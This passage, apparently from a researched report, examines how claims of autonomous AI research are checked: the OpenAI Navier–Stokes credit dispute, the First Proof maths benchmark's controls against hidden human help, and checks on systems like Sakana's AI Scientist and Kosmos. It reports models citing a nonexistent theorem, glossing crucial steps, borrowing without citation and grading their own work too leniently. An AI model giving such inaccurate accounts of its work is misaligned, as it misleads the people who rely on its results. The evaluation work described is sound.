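| 7–8 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish, about 12 hours before OpenAI | Quanta Magazine |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes | OpenAI |

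Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed flows that blow up under a rough force. After most of a year of slow progress, he and Alpöge made the force smooth and extended the method to the Euler equations. They put their drafts into Codex throughout. When Buckmaster learnt on 6 September that OpenAI had a proof with a smooth force, he took it as a warning sign, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. He thought it unlikely that a model would settle on it within days from the problem statement alone.

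By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI first told him that the model had received only the problem statement. During the call, he learnt that a whole team had worked on the problem, that it had set the model easier problems first, and that Codex had written the prompt he had seen. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's account of asking about the Codex sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and "did not get an answer". He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the pair's data and isn't accusing anyone.

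OpenAI describes a search over many problems at once. It gave versions A and B to some groups of agents and versions C and D to others. The agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and obtained blow-up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. When a version of the model with more training became available, OpenAI switched the agents to it.

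The two sides' accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI could have found the proof without seeing the pair's drafts but started looking for it because of a rumour about them. It is therefore better to ask separately whether the agents read the drafts, whether the model was trained on them, and whether the rumours affected what OpenAI did.

### Did the agents read the pair's drafts?

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. Whether this is true is the easiest of the three questions to answer, because opening a file normally leaves a record. An auditor would need the agents' tool calls, a list of what the cached internet contained, and the access records for stored Codex sessions from mid-August onwards. The auditor could inspect these in private and publish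 only the conclusion.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge could give the drafts to the auditor, who could use software to search the messages for phrases from them. The denial is more credible than a vague one would be because it is specific enough that OpenAI's own records could refute it. Buckmaster has presented no evidence against it.

### Did OpenAI train the model on them?

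OpenAI's denial doesn't cover training, where it says the pair's de-identified data is unlikely to have contributed but could have. De-identifying a conversation removes names and other details that point to a person, but it normally leaves in the mathematics, including any new lemma someone has typed.

Buckmaster and Alpöge could probably narrow this down by checking their accounts. According to Popular AI, OpenAI may train on what people type into personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless they opt out, but by default it excludes business products and its programming interface. If every session came from an excluded account, OpenAI's rules would have kept the drafts out of training. If not, OpenAI would have to establish which user data went into each version of the model, and when. The August breakthrough came 13 days before training began, which leaves little time for it to have entered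 the data, but the pair had been working for most of a year, so their earlier work had more time to enter it. During the run, OpenAI also switched to a version with more training, so it would need to check the later data too.

OpenAI argues that the proofs differ significantly and that even the Euler results differ, because the pair's flow has an outside force and the agents' flow has none. This is good evidence against copying, since a model that had only memorised the pair's proof would not have produced blow-up without a force. It is weaker evidence that the agents had no help from the pair's work, because a strategy found in a draft can be used to prove a different theorem. Buckmaster thought that the pair's further, unreleased work suggested a path to the unforced Euler result.

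The projects could also be similar without a leak, if both teams started from the same published ideas. The European Mathematical Society (2026) says that OpenAI's proof follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. The agents could have read those papers on the cached internet, or the model could have learnt them in training. To find evidence of a leak, specialists should look for steps that appear in both teams' proofs but not in the earlier literature. They can start without OpenAI's help, since both teams have published proofs.

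The comparison might well be inconclusive. In that case, the Euler result would be the best candidate for an experiment. OpenAI could give the task to a version of the model trained without any user data and see whether it still finds the proof. OpenAI would have to cut off the model's internet access, because the answer is now public. The experiment would need about 100 agents rather than 10,000. Success would show that the pair's drafts were unnecessary, but not whether the original model had used them.

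A similar allegation concerns the non-sofic group, one of the ten results OpenAI announced in August. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, a newsletter about AI and science, relays a second-hand report that the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun believe their ChatGPT conversations about the problem contributed to the model's proof. Their suspicion is not evidence that this happened. The same checks would apply, beginning with their account settings. Two such suspicions within a month also show that secrecy about training can damage expert users' trust in OpenAI. They have reason to worry whenever a model solves a problem they had discussed with it, even if training on their conversations played no part. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the issue as whether researchers can safely use these tools for unpublished discoveries.

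### Did the rumours affect the problem or the method?

OpenAI acknowledges that the rumours and the improvement in its new model prompted its effort. It says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes only later, because the agents had succeeded with the Euler equations.

Willison compares the situation to computer security, where Anil Madhavapeddy has argued that a rumour of a bug is now enough for someone to find it with agents. OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, which would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Few people would spend that much on a problem that had gone unsolved for 90 years unless they had some reason to think it could now be solved.

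The influence on the method is harder to establish. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of rumours on the internet, but he could find none online from 1 September. The earliest public rumour he identifies dates from 4 September. Woit had heard that the news went from Alpöge's colleagues at Anthropic to people at OpenAI, possibly with some information about the pair's methods. He presents this as hearsay, but it would matter a great deal if true, because a detail such as "they did it by adding a smooth force" would reveal the approach, while news that someone had solved a prize problem would reveal very little.

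Even the pair's names would have been informative, because Buckmaster is known for work on fluid equations. OpenAI says that it "later realized" whom the rumour was about but doesn't say when. On 3 September, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that the rumour was probably about him, and that he and Alpöge had results they would soon post. If the Euler agents started at the same time as the first groups, their 50 hours also ended around 3 September. This coincidence makes the exact order of events important, but it doesn't prove that the message led OpenAI to move the other agents to Navier–Stokes, because the Euler agents' success is a sufficient reason for the move.

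Three kinds of dated record would settle most of this. The first messages in which people at OpenAI passed on the rumour would show what it contained. The second kind is the full set of prompts, including those Codex wrote. If the early prompts for versions C and D contain only the official statements, and the later ones add only what the agents had found, the method didn't come from the rumour. The third is a record of when OpenAI moved agents between problems, which would show whether the move followed the Euler result.

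### What mathematicians asked for

With its announcement, OpenAI published a 166-page proof, a Lean formalisation, and the description of the run summarised above. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts. The announcement didn't include the prompts, any agent logs or a description of the training data.

Woit asked for the missing records the day after the announcement. He wants mathematicians to adopt experimental science's rule that people who publish a result must also describe how they got it. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI would have to disclose which agents, training data and prompts it used, and when it sent the prompts. This would help settle who deserves priority and let others learn the methods. Journals could also treat a result differently if someone had obtained it just by telling an agent to solve the problem.

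Andrew, a reader of Woit's blog, objected that nobody asks this of human mathematicians. A person may have the decisive idea while taking out the bins, and a proof that a computer can check is already more reproducible than most research. That's a fair point about correctness, but Woit replied that reproducibility wasn't his aim. He wants mathematicians to understand how these tools produce results so that they can decide how to deal with them. The cases also differ in practice, because a mathematician can't log every thought, whereas OpenAI could have kept its prompts and messages, and it did publish a count of the messages.

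The problem of leaked ideas is older than AI. Peter Shor, commenting on the same post, recalled a researcher who mentioned a problem and a general approach to someone at another university. That person posted a similar result soon afterwards, and there was little the first researcher could do. Shor thought the attention on Navier–Stokes might make it possible to find out what happened this time.

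The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence advises OpenAI on such releases. According to Woit, the group wants companies to explain how they achieve their results, but would prefer them to stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models altogether. Stopping would prevent a company from using a private model to get ahead of its own customers. But it wouldn't settle whether a model had learned from unpublished drafts, since a public model can learn from them too.

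Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, issued a declaration on 11 September. Tao (2026) published the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and explained that the signatories had felt the matter was too urgent to consult more widely. Their main complaint is that AI companies treat open problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians value them for the understanding gained by solving them. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, reports that Tao had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video months before the declaration.

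According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, the medallists also say in the declaration that companies have announced some AI solutions too hastily to write them up properly, identify the new ideas or cite earlier research. They believe this has caused serious problems of attribution and plagiarism. In effect, they are asking companies to meet the standard that mathematicians already apply to one another. That standard would help most when a system borrows from published papers, since an expert with enough time can supply the missing citations, and less when it recalls private drafts, because nobody can cite a source they don't know the model used.

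More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September, but some mathematicians disagreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that mathematicians have already accepted computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb, and that they can interpret an AI system's output as a community. He may be right about understanding, which can come years after a proof, but attribution is easiest to check while the company still has the prompts, access records and training data.

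## How can a test be run so that human help is ruled out?

The Navier–Stokes dispute is hard to settle because OpenAI planned, ran and recorded the work itself, and everyone else has to reconstruct it afterwards. A test can avoid this problem if someone other than the developer chooses the problems, starts the run and keeps the records. The best example is First Proof, run by university mathematicians. Participants ran their own systems in the first batch, in February 2026, and nobody else could tell how much help those systems had. The organisers therefore ran the second and third batches themselves.

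### February 2026: participants run their own systems

The first batch was ten questions that Abouzaid and colleagues had answered in their own research but not yet published. Most were lemmas, small results needed to prove a larger theorem, with proofs of about five pages or less. The group posted the questions with encrypted answers on 5 February and released the answers just before midnight on 13 February. In between, anyone could try the questions with any system.

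The answers had never appeared online or in a talk, so a system couldn't look them up or recall them. The questions were slightly less secret, because the group tried about 20 candidates on Google's and OpenAI's public models while choosing them. The group turned off data sharing for training, but Google still kept such chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. Both companies therefore held some of the questions, but not the answers, for a while before the test began.

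The organisers had much less control over human help. They asked participants to "ideally" share a complete transcript, but had no way of checking one. OpenAI remarked that an academic department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the problems within the week. A correct proof at the end of the week was therefore weak evidence, on its own, that an AI system had found it.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part

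OpenAI entered an internal model that was still in training. Early in the week it solved problems 9 and 10, and later versions solved at least three more, by the company's estimate. Staff suggested strategies, chose among attempts, and asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts had read them. They also set up an exchange between the model and ChatGPT about verification, formatting and style.

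Someone who asks a model to "please expand step 4" supplies no mathematics but still reveals that step 4 is weak, which usually only an expert could have noticed. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) would be inclined to count the result of such an exchange as autonomous if the full transcript were public and contained no human ideas, but they add that "expertise is already required to identify possible weak points to ask about".

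OpenAI disclosed all of this help and conceded that its process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation". It at first thought that six of its proofs were probably right, but later gave up on one. It also published an appendix of prompts and examples that "aim to simulate" what its staff had typed. The appendix shows what kinds of message the staff sent, but readers would need the real messages to judge how much each one gave away.

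Google DeepMind's team did much less during its run. They pasted the ten problem statements into Aletheia without changing a word and sent no further messages. They then used a second prompt, fixed in advance, to have Gemini Deep Think check each proof, repair small faults and typeset the result. Gemini Deep Think rejected one proof as wrong and revised two others.

The team ran two versions of Aletheia on different base models. Both offered solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. The team judged that one version solved four problems, the other solved five, and together they solved all six. However, two of the seven experts who read the proof for problem 8 considered it incomplete.

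Feng and colleagues write that there was "absolutely no human intervention" in generating the solutions, but they say they used their own expertise to choose between the versions. The choice mattered for problems 5, 7 and 8, where only one version was right. Those three choices supplied at most three bits of information, which is too little to explain the proofs but enough to raise the score to six. The rules didn't seem to forbid this kind of selection, which the team called a "potentially huge performance advantage".

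The Aletheia team emailed the solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, so Aletheia can't have copied the answers published later. But the email doesn't show what happened earlier in the week, so readers have to rely on the team's word and on the prompts and outputs it published. Nothing suggests that the team's account is false, but an outsider could not have detected an unreported session in which someone gave Aletheia a hint.

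This made the scores hard to interpret. Scientific American reported that in February the companies' "opaque, internal efforts" did far better than their public models. Perhaps the internal models were better, or perhaps people had helped them more, in which case their scores overstate what AI can do alone.

It was also hard to tell which answers were right, because First Proof didn't grade them. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt estimates that the models together solved "maybe eight" of the problems while producing "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

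### June 2026: the organisers take over

For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues decided to run every test themselves because they could not otherwise be certain about prompts and human interaction. They accepted four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a single prompt for each problem, and three harnesses that university teams had built around public models.

| Step | What First Proof did | Hidden help this blocks |
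|---|---|---|
| Collecting problems (March–May) | Asked for unpublished problems with proofs of at most eight pages, and barred the authors from discussing them with any AI service that keeps data | A solution in the training data |
| Screening (23–30 April) | Tried the problems on several public models and dropped two that followed quickly from published work | Looking up the answer |
| Fixing the systems | Required complete code that could run without its makers | Changes made after seeing the problems |
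| Starting the runs (28 May–1 June) | Rented a new computer for each system and restricted incoming connections | Notes from earlier sessions, or a person logging in |
| Input | Supplied the ten problems once, with no further messages | Hints, corrections and encouragement |
| Time limit | Stopped each run after 24 hours | Help from people who need several days |
| Records | Published the code, logs, solutions and costs | Unreported edits and failures |
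| Grading (4–8 June) | Hid each system's name and sent its solutions to two or three experts | A developer choosing among its own attempts, or a famous name swaying the referees |

During screening, the models ran under zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store what people send. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available on those terms, so the organisers left it out of the screening and first gave it the problems in the test itself. None of the screening models solved any of the ten final problems within the 30 minutes allowed. The scores therefore measure performance on problems that slightly weaker or less persistent systems had already failed to solve.

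First Proof controlled the computers that ran the harnesses, but the models ran on their providers' own servers. In theory, a company could have had someone read the problems as they arrived and secretly substitute a better answer. This would be awkward to arrange inside a service that is constantly answering public requests, and there is no sign that anyone did it. Still, the possibility is a good reason for the organisers to call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed" rather than certain.

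A "one-shot" system could still draft, criticise and discard as many proofs as its harness's code and the time limit allowed, as long as it handed in one solution per problem. Software selected among the proofs, using rules that people had written before they saw the problems.

Because nobody was supervising the systems, technical faults could cost them points. ProofCouncil, the harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, gave no answer to problem 6 because of errors from OpenAI's servers, while the organisers got ChatGPT's answer to the same problem on a separate retry. Princeton's harness, Momus, had timeouts or similar faults in at least four of its calls to the model. In an ordinary research project, someone would have noticed such faults and restarted the system, so the test partly measured how robust the code was.

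### Grading without knowing the author

Thirty mathematicians graded the solutions, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard, without knowing which system had written each one. Referees were to choose minor over major revisions if a specialist could fix the fault so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair. A grade of "minor revisions" or better counted as a pass, and a correct and comprehensible proof got at least that, however bad its citations were.

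The grading wasn't completely blind, because the editors knew which system was which and made the final decisions. First Proof also accepts unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, though none of this money pays its editors or directors. In practice the editors had little opportunity to favour anyone, because the referees disagreed in only one of the 39 cases about whether a solution should pass. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the referees' recommendations.

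The same paper provides evidence that a system shouldn't grade its own work. In one experiment, agents built at UCLA reviewed their own intermediate results and rejected 3 out of 831. A separate AI checker then looked at 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, or about 10%. The researchers didn't pick the 206 at random, so this rate isn't an estimate for the whole set, but the agents had clearly been too lenient.

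### What the systems proved in June

| System | Solutions submitted | Passed | Cost of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 10 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | 10 | 1 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* warns against reading this as a score of 70%, because no single system solved seven. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven", presumably because ProofCouncil might well have solved problem 6 if the servers had worked. UCLA's harness, which used the same underlying model as ChatGPT, passed on the same five problems but cost 41 times as much.

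The most impressive solution was ProofCouncil's answer to problem 5, which was to determine whether a system described by an equation for heat flow, with random noise and a sudden push at zero, can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The three mathematicians who contributed the problem took four to five weeks to prove that it can't. ProofCouncil also proved this, with a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees called its proof essentially flawless. This is much better evidence of unaided work than any entry from February, because nobody on the team could send the system a message and the proof took a different route from the only human solution known at the time.

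No system solved problem 4, which came from the geometer Larry Guth. ChatGPT's attempt cited a theorem that does not appear in the earlier Guth paper it named. The theorem was almost exactly what ChatGPT had to prove, and the attempt deduced the answer from it in a few lines. For problem 8, ChatGPT explained the easy material at length but covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph, citing important works that didn't support it. An expert who knew the papers could spot these failures, but a reader who judged the proofs by their style might not.

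The referees' strongest complaints were about borrowing. Problem 2 is a variation on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently published. Schwartz worded the problem so that a system couldn't just quote the theorem, but would have to find its own proof or translate the published one into a new setting. All three passing solutions translated the published proof. ProofCouncil's kept Schwartz's terminology and the labels B, T, D and H without citing the paper, and UCLA's didn't cite it either. ChatGPT's cited it, but not for the half of the argument that came from it. Abouzaid and colleagues think a journal would probably have rejected a human author immediately for borrowing as ProofCouncil did.

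The referees found missing or incorrect references in at least 11 of the 17 passing solutions. The controls had kept out human help during the run, but they couldn't keep out published work, and the organisers didn't want them to, since looking things up is a normal part of research. How much originality a pass shows therefore depends on how close the problem was to published work. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew the paper to solve problem 2 fairly quickly, and thought someone who didn't know it might work on the problem for years.

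Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said that the unsolved problems may have been further from the existing literature and weren't necessarily harder, according to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of Nature's report.

### The third batch, October 2026

The organisers repeated the test between 2 and 5 October with ten new problems, newer models and proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees now gave each solution separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. A blank answer scored zero and a wrong proof could score less, so a system that couldn't solve a problem was better off leaving it blank. A solution counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

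| System | Main model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one call per problem | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, which anyone can download | 0 |

Each problem was solved by at least one system. Siege submitted answers to only five problems and got three right, so it was more dependable than its total suggests. Humanize's run cost about $2,000, and all its submissions contained major errors. Citations had improved but were still poor. First Proof (2026) reports that referees judged them adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

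OpenAI's single-prompt entry solved five of ten problems in June and seven of ten in October, while its cost fell from $117 to $36. The fall in cost is clear, but the higher score may be partly luck. A system with a constant 60% chance of solving each problem would score five or less in 37% of batches and seven or more in 38%. The problems and the marking scheme also changed, so *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches. A batch of ten problems is too small to reliably distinguish a score of nine from a score of seven, though it can distinguish nine from zero.

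These scores apply to models that were public at the start of October. First Proof plans its next batch for the first half of January 2027 and will test downloadable models separately to find out how they fail.

### Expertise in the harness

A one-shot test can't exclude advice that people build into a harness beforehand. In June, ChatGPT's prompt contained instructions to give a rigorous proof with careful citations and to "work very hard", but no advice about any branch of mathematics. The university harnesses contain far more instructions, written by people who had studied how models fail at proofs.

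That help is legitimate as long as the designers haven't seen the problems, and anyone can inspect it because the code is public. But it means the score reflects the designers' work as well as the models'. ProofCouncil's nine correct answers came from several models and a team's knowledge of how to organise them, whereas Astra's seven are closer to what a mathematician would get by pasting in a question. The harness may account for the difference, but ProofCouncil also called other companies' models and cost 52 times as much, so the comparison doesn't isolate the harness's effect.

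The test also covers only the last stage of research, because mathematicians have already chosen each problem, stated it precisely and proved that it has an answer.

### Problems that work only once

The human work is a bigger burden than the expense of running the models. The June runs cost about $9,100 in total, but the organisers also needed 30 referees and a supply of good problems. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year. Once the organisers publish the answers, they can't reuse those questions for the same test.

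The UCLA group's later work shows how hard it is to rule out human help. In September the group's new harness, Ansatz, tried the second batch again, and Jiang and colleagues report passes on all ten problems. But the answers had been public for three months. The group turned off web search so that the model couldn't look them up, but it could still have recalled them if they were in its training data. Ansatz solved eight problems within the original time limit. The team then gave it more time on the other two, and an operator forced it to seek strategic advice before it solved the ninth. The tenth pass was for a partial result. An AI system, rather than referees, had checked the proofs.

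The paper reports each of these departures, and the harness may well be better than its predecessor. But the score of ten can't be compared with the five that UCLA's earlier harness scored in June, because the model, time allowed, human involvement and grading all differed.

*FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test that needs neither secret answers nor referees. It consists of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Every model works in the same published harness with a budget of $300 per problem, and Lean checks the proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and four other models solved none. A problem stays usable until someone solves it, and the number of attempted problems is public from the start. But an open problem may already have an overlooked solution in the literature, and a model may fail because nobody could solve the problem for $300. First Proof's problems are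 better for measuring ability because people have already solved them with a reasonable amount of work.

### Could First Proof test unreleased models?

First Proof accepts only public models, which excludes the systems behind some of the most striking claims. 王 reports that the rule kept Aletheia out of the June test, and OpenAI used an internal model for its October collection. The organisers want the test to be transparent and useful to mathematicians, who want to know what they can get from models available to them. But the rule also means that First Proof doesn't test the claims that outsiders find hardest to check.

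In February the organisers were open to agreements letting companies test models on new questions before they became public. Such an agreement would need safeguards to replace the protection that comes from using a public service. The company could publish a hash of the model's files before the organisers finished choosing the problems, so that it couldn't secretly train the model further. First Proof would then send the problems from its own computer. During the run, the company's servers would have no other outside connection, and an independent observer or the hardware attestation described earlier would confirm that the model matching the hash had produced the answers.

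A short time limit would help too, because people need time to solve the problems. But 24 hours isn't always short enough. The people who wrote problem 7 in the June batch settled it in about half a day at most, so a company's mathematicians could have done the same. A stricter limit would handicap systems that need long runs, such as OpenAI's, which ran for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes.

The company would also have to agree in advance that First Proof could publish the score, whatever it was. Otherwise companies would enter many models and announce only the good results. If the logs would reveal too much, First Proof could publish only their hash and have an outside expert read them, as suggested earlier for private records. Other researchers still couldn't rerun the test, so these results should appear separately from those of public models.

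A simpler solution is to wait until the model is released and test it then. First Proof tested GPT-6 Astra only about two months after OpenAI announced its ten results from an internal version. But waiting solves only part of the problem. First Proof tested the released model with one call per problem, at a total cost of $36, which is little evidence of what an internal version could do with thousands of agents and a budget of millions of dollars.

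## How are claims of autonomous research checked outside mathematics?

A mathematician or a proof checker such as Lean can decide from the text of a proof whether it is right. A paper in biology or machine learning reports events that happened in a test tube or on a computer, so a reader can't tell from the text alone whether they took place. These fields need other checks, most of which are weaker. Those checks also test the result and provide little evidence about who produced it.

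### What can replace a proof checker?

One small job in chemistry involved most of the available checks. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 analysed a contract laboratory's raw files for a routine sample. One file was in an undocumented format. Claude worked out how it encoded the data, then confirmed its reading by reproducing the totals the instrument had recorded for all 2,664 scans. This is an executable test, meaning that a program can run it, and a wrong reading would almost certainly fail.

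The other file contained a spectrum, in which each peak comes from one or more hydrogen atoms. Claude suspected that four broad peaks came from hydrogens attached to nitrogen or oxygen, and proposed adding heavy water, which makes such peaks shrink or vanish. The laboratory had already done this physical experiment. It had also analysed the files itself and found the sample to be 96.33% pure, compared with Claude's figure of 96.4%. This agreement is replication, but both analyses used the same measurements, so a fault in the instrument would have affected both. Experts would have to judge whether the analysis was worth doing, because none of these checks could show that.

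| Check | What it can settle | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Executable test | Whether a program gets the reported score | The test measures the wrong thing, or the system has tuned its program to the test |
| Physical experiment | Whether the predicted effect occurs | People misread the measurement |
| Replication | Whether someone else gets the same result | Both teams use the same faulty data |
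| Expert judgement | Whether a result is plausible, new and interesting | Experts disagree, or don't know about unpublished work |
| An AI model's opinion | Which outputs deserve a closer look | The model overlooks the kinds of mistake it makes itself |

Ding and colleagues rank checks in a similar order, with formal proof at the top and a model's opinion at the bottom. The order is only rough, because a physical experiment is only as good as its measurements. An automated laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned how it had identified them. A model's opinion does seem to belong at the bottom, since the team behind ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own work.

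Good records make all these checks easier. Adam, a robot scientist described in 2009, formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in experiments. It logged its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form, so anyone could trace a conclusion back to the work behind it. Ding and colleagues call Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Research agents built on language models can do far more than Adam, but they often leave a poorer record.

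### What 24 research systems disclose

For their August 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues screened 125 candidate works, kept 35, and read 26 of them in full. Two of the 26 were studies or position papers, and the other 24 described runnable systems. For each system, they noted which stages of research it covers, how autonomous it is, how its developers evaluated it, and what they released. They also noted where people intervene, how anyone checked that the results were new, and whether the developers explained how they selected the results.

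| What the developers disclosed | Systems out of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Where people intervene | 21 | 88% |
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Random seeds or a trace of the run | 9 | 38% |
| A method for checking novelty | 9 | 38% |

A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. Without the seed or a trace, an outsider who has the code can run the system again but can't reproduce the run behind the paper. The 88% figure offers only limited reassurance about claims of autonomy, because a developer can disclose that a person approves each plan without recording which plans that person rejected.

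Nine of the 24 systems in the survey were closed-loop, meaning that the result of one experiment determined the next without a person in between. In seven of them the loop only reran things mechanically, and in another the developers claimed more but had no external check. The ninth, a materials-science system from 2020 called CAMEO, did have validated measurements inside its loop, but it predates agents built on language models. So none of the newer systems demonstrated an outside check, during the run, of whether its findings were right. Without one, a system that accepts a false result early on may spend the rest of the run building on it.

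These figures are less certain than they look. When a second person coded the same works, the two coders agreed less often about autonomy, novelty and selection than about what the developers had released. The 83% for code is therefore more reliable than the 38% for novelty checks, and the closed-loop finding depends on some of the hardest judgements. With only 24 systems, changing one verdict moves a percentage by about four points. Ding and colleagues treat the less certain rates as showing only a direction. A team that reported no check may still have done one, such as a thorough literature search.

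They finish with a reporting checklist for reviewers, which lists the failure each disclosure addresses and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept. For example, a stated selection rule helps reviewers spot a lucky result picked from many attempts, and seeds and traces help them spot a run that nobody can repeat. Like an interaction card, a checklist depends on the honesty of the people who fill it in, but it's harder for them to leave out a failed run when they have to report the number of runs.

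### The AI Scientist goes through peer review

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, tested its AI Scientist through peer review, the usual form of expert judgement in science. The system is meant to do machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* how they gave it the broad theme of a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The theme was the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had failed to overcome them.

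The system proposed ideas within this theme and wrote the code to test them. Its experiments had four stages: getting a first version to work, tuning the settings, carrying out the main research plan, and removing parts of the method to see which mattered. It tried several versions at each stage and carried the best one into the next. Then it wrote up the results, looked for papers to cite, and reviewed its own manuscript.

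Sakana's researchers filtered their AI system's outputs at every stage and chose three manuscripts to submit. They checked that each idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and that the formatting was right. They didn't change anything in the three papers.

Yamada and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, because without it the system would have produced the same three papers alongside many others. They are right about what the papers contain, as long as the system developed each idea separately, but somebody would still have had to find the three. Suppose the system had begun with 40 ideas (an invented number). There are 9,880 ways to choose three of them, so the choice adds at most about 13 bits of information. That is far too little to write a paper, but it may be enough to change a paper's chances with reviewers. Incorrect implementations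 are one of the system's common failures, and reviewers who read only a manuscript can easily miss them. By checking the code, Sakana's researchers removed some of the system's worst mistakes before anyone else could judge it.

The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave one of the three AI-generated papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, from "weak accept" to "accept", which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short of acceptance. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the successful paper, but Sakana withdrew it, as it had planned to do with any AI-generated paper that passed review.

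The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so this was a fairly easy test. One acceptance out of three is also weak evidence of the papers' typical quality, because if each had only a 20% chance of acceptance, there would still be a 49% chance that at least one got in. Sakana's own researchers also reviewed the papers and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. Their modest verdict is more believable because they had good reason to be generous.

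The system also includes an Automated Reviewer, which Yamada and colleagues used to show that newer models write better papers. They report that it predicts conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy, which gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight, was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference. But it was more lenient, accepting 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the human reviewers in the earlier experiment accepted 17%. Given the share of papers in the 2025 set that the conference had accepted, more than four in ten of the papers the Automated Reviewer recommended were ones the conference had rejected. A lenient reviewer can still be useful for ranking models, but its approval is weak evidence that any particular paper is sound.

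Sakana's next system relies more on executable tests. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) describe how a research project starts with a program that scores every candidate solution. A second program can then score the best one on separate data, which helps catch a solution tuned to the first test. In one project, the system produced an optimisation method that matched or beat CMA-ES, an established method, on five of seven control tasks it hadn't seen before. The new method is now part of a software library, so other people can try it on their own tasks.

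These tests are a clear improvement on an AI reviewer's score. However, agents may also write the scoring programs, and another agent then judges whether the programs test what the researchers wanted. When that happens, the system's strongest check depends on an agent's judgment, which is its weakest. A development version of the system helped with a paper that the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted. People had edited and verified that paper to a limited extent, so its acceptance is evidence about what people and the system can do together.

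### Kosmos and its 102 statements

Experts can also test the individual statements in an AI system's report, as they did for Kosmos, a system built by the company Edison Scientific. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective. Kosmos then works for up to 12 hours, repeatedly analysing the data, reading papers and proposing what to do next. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Every statement in its reports cites either a publication or the notebook containing the relevant analysis, so a reader can see what it is based on.

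Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts couldn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They had to redo the analysis themselves or search the literature, which is a much better test than asking whether a statement sounds plausible. (The counts below follow from the percentages.)

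| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
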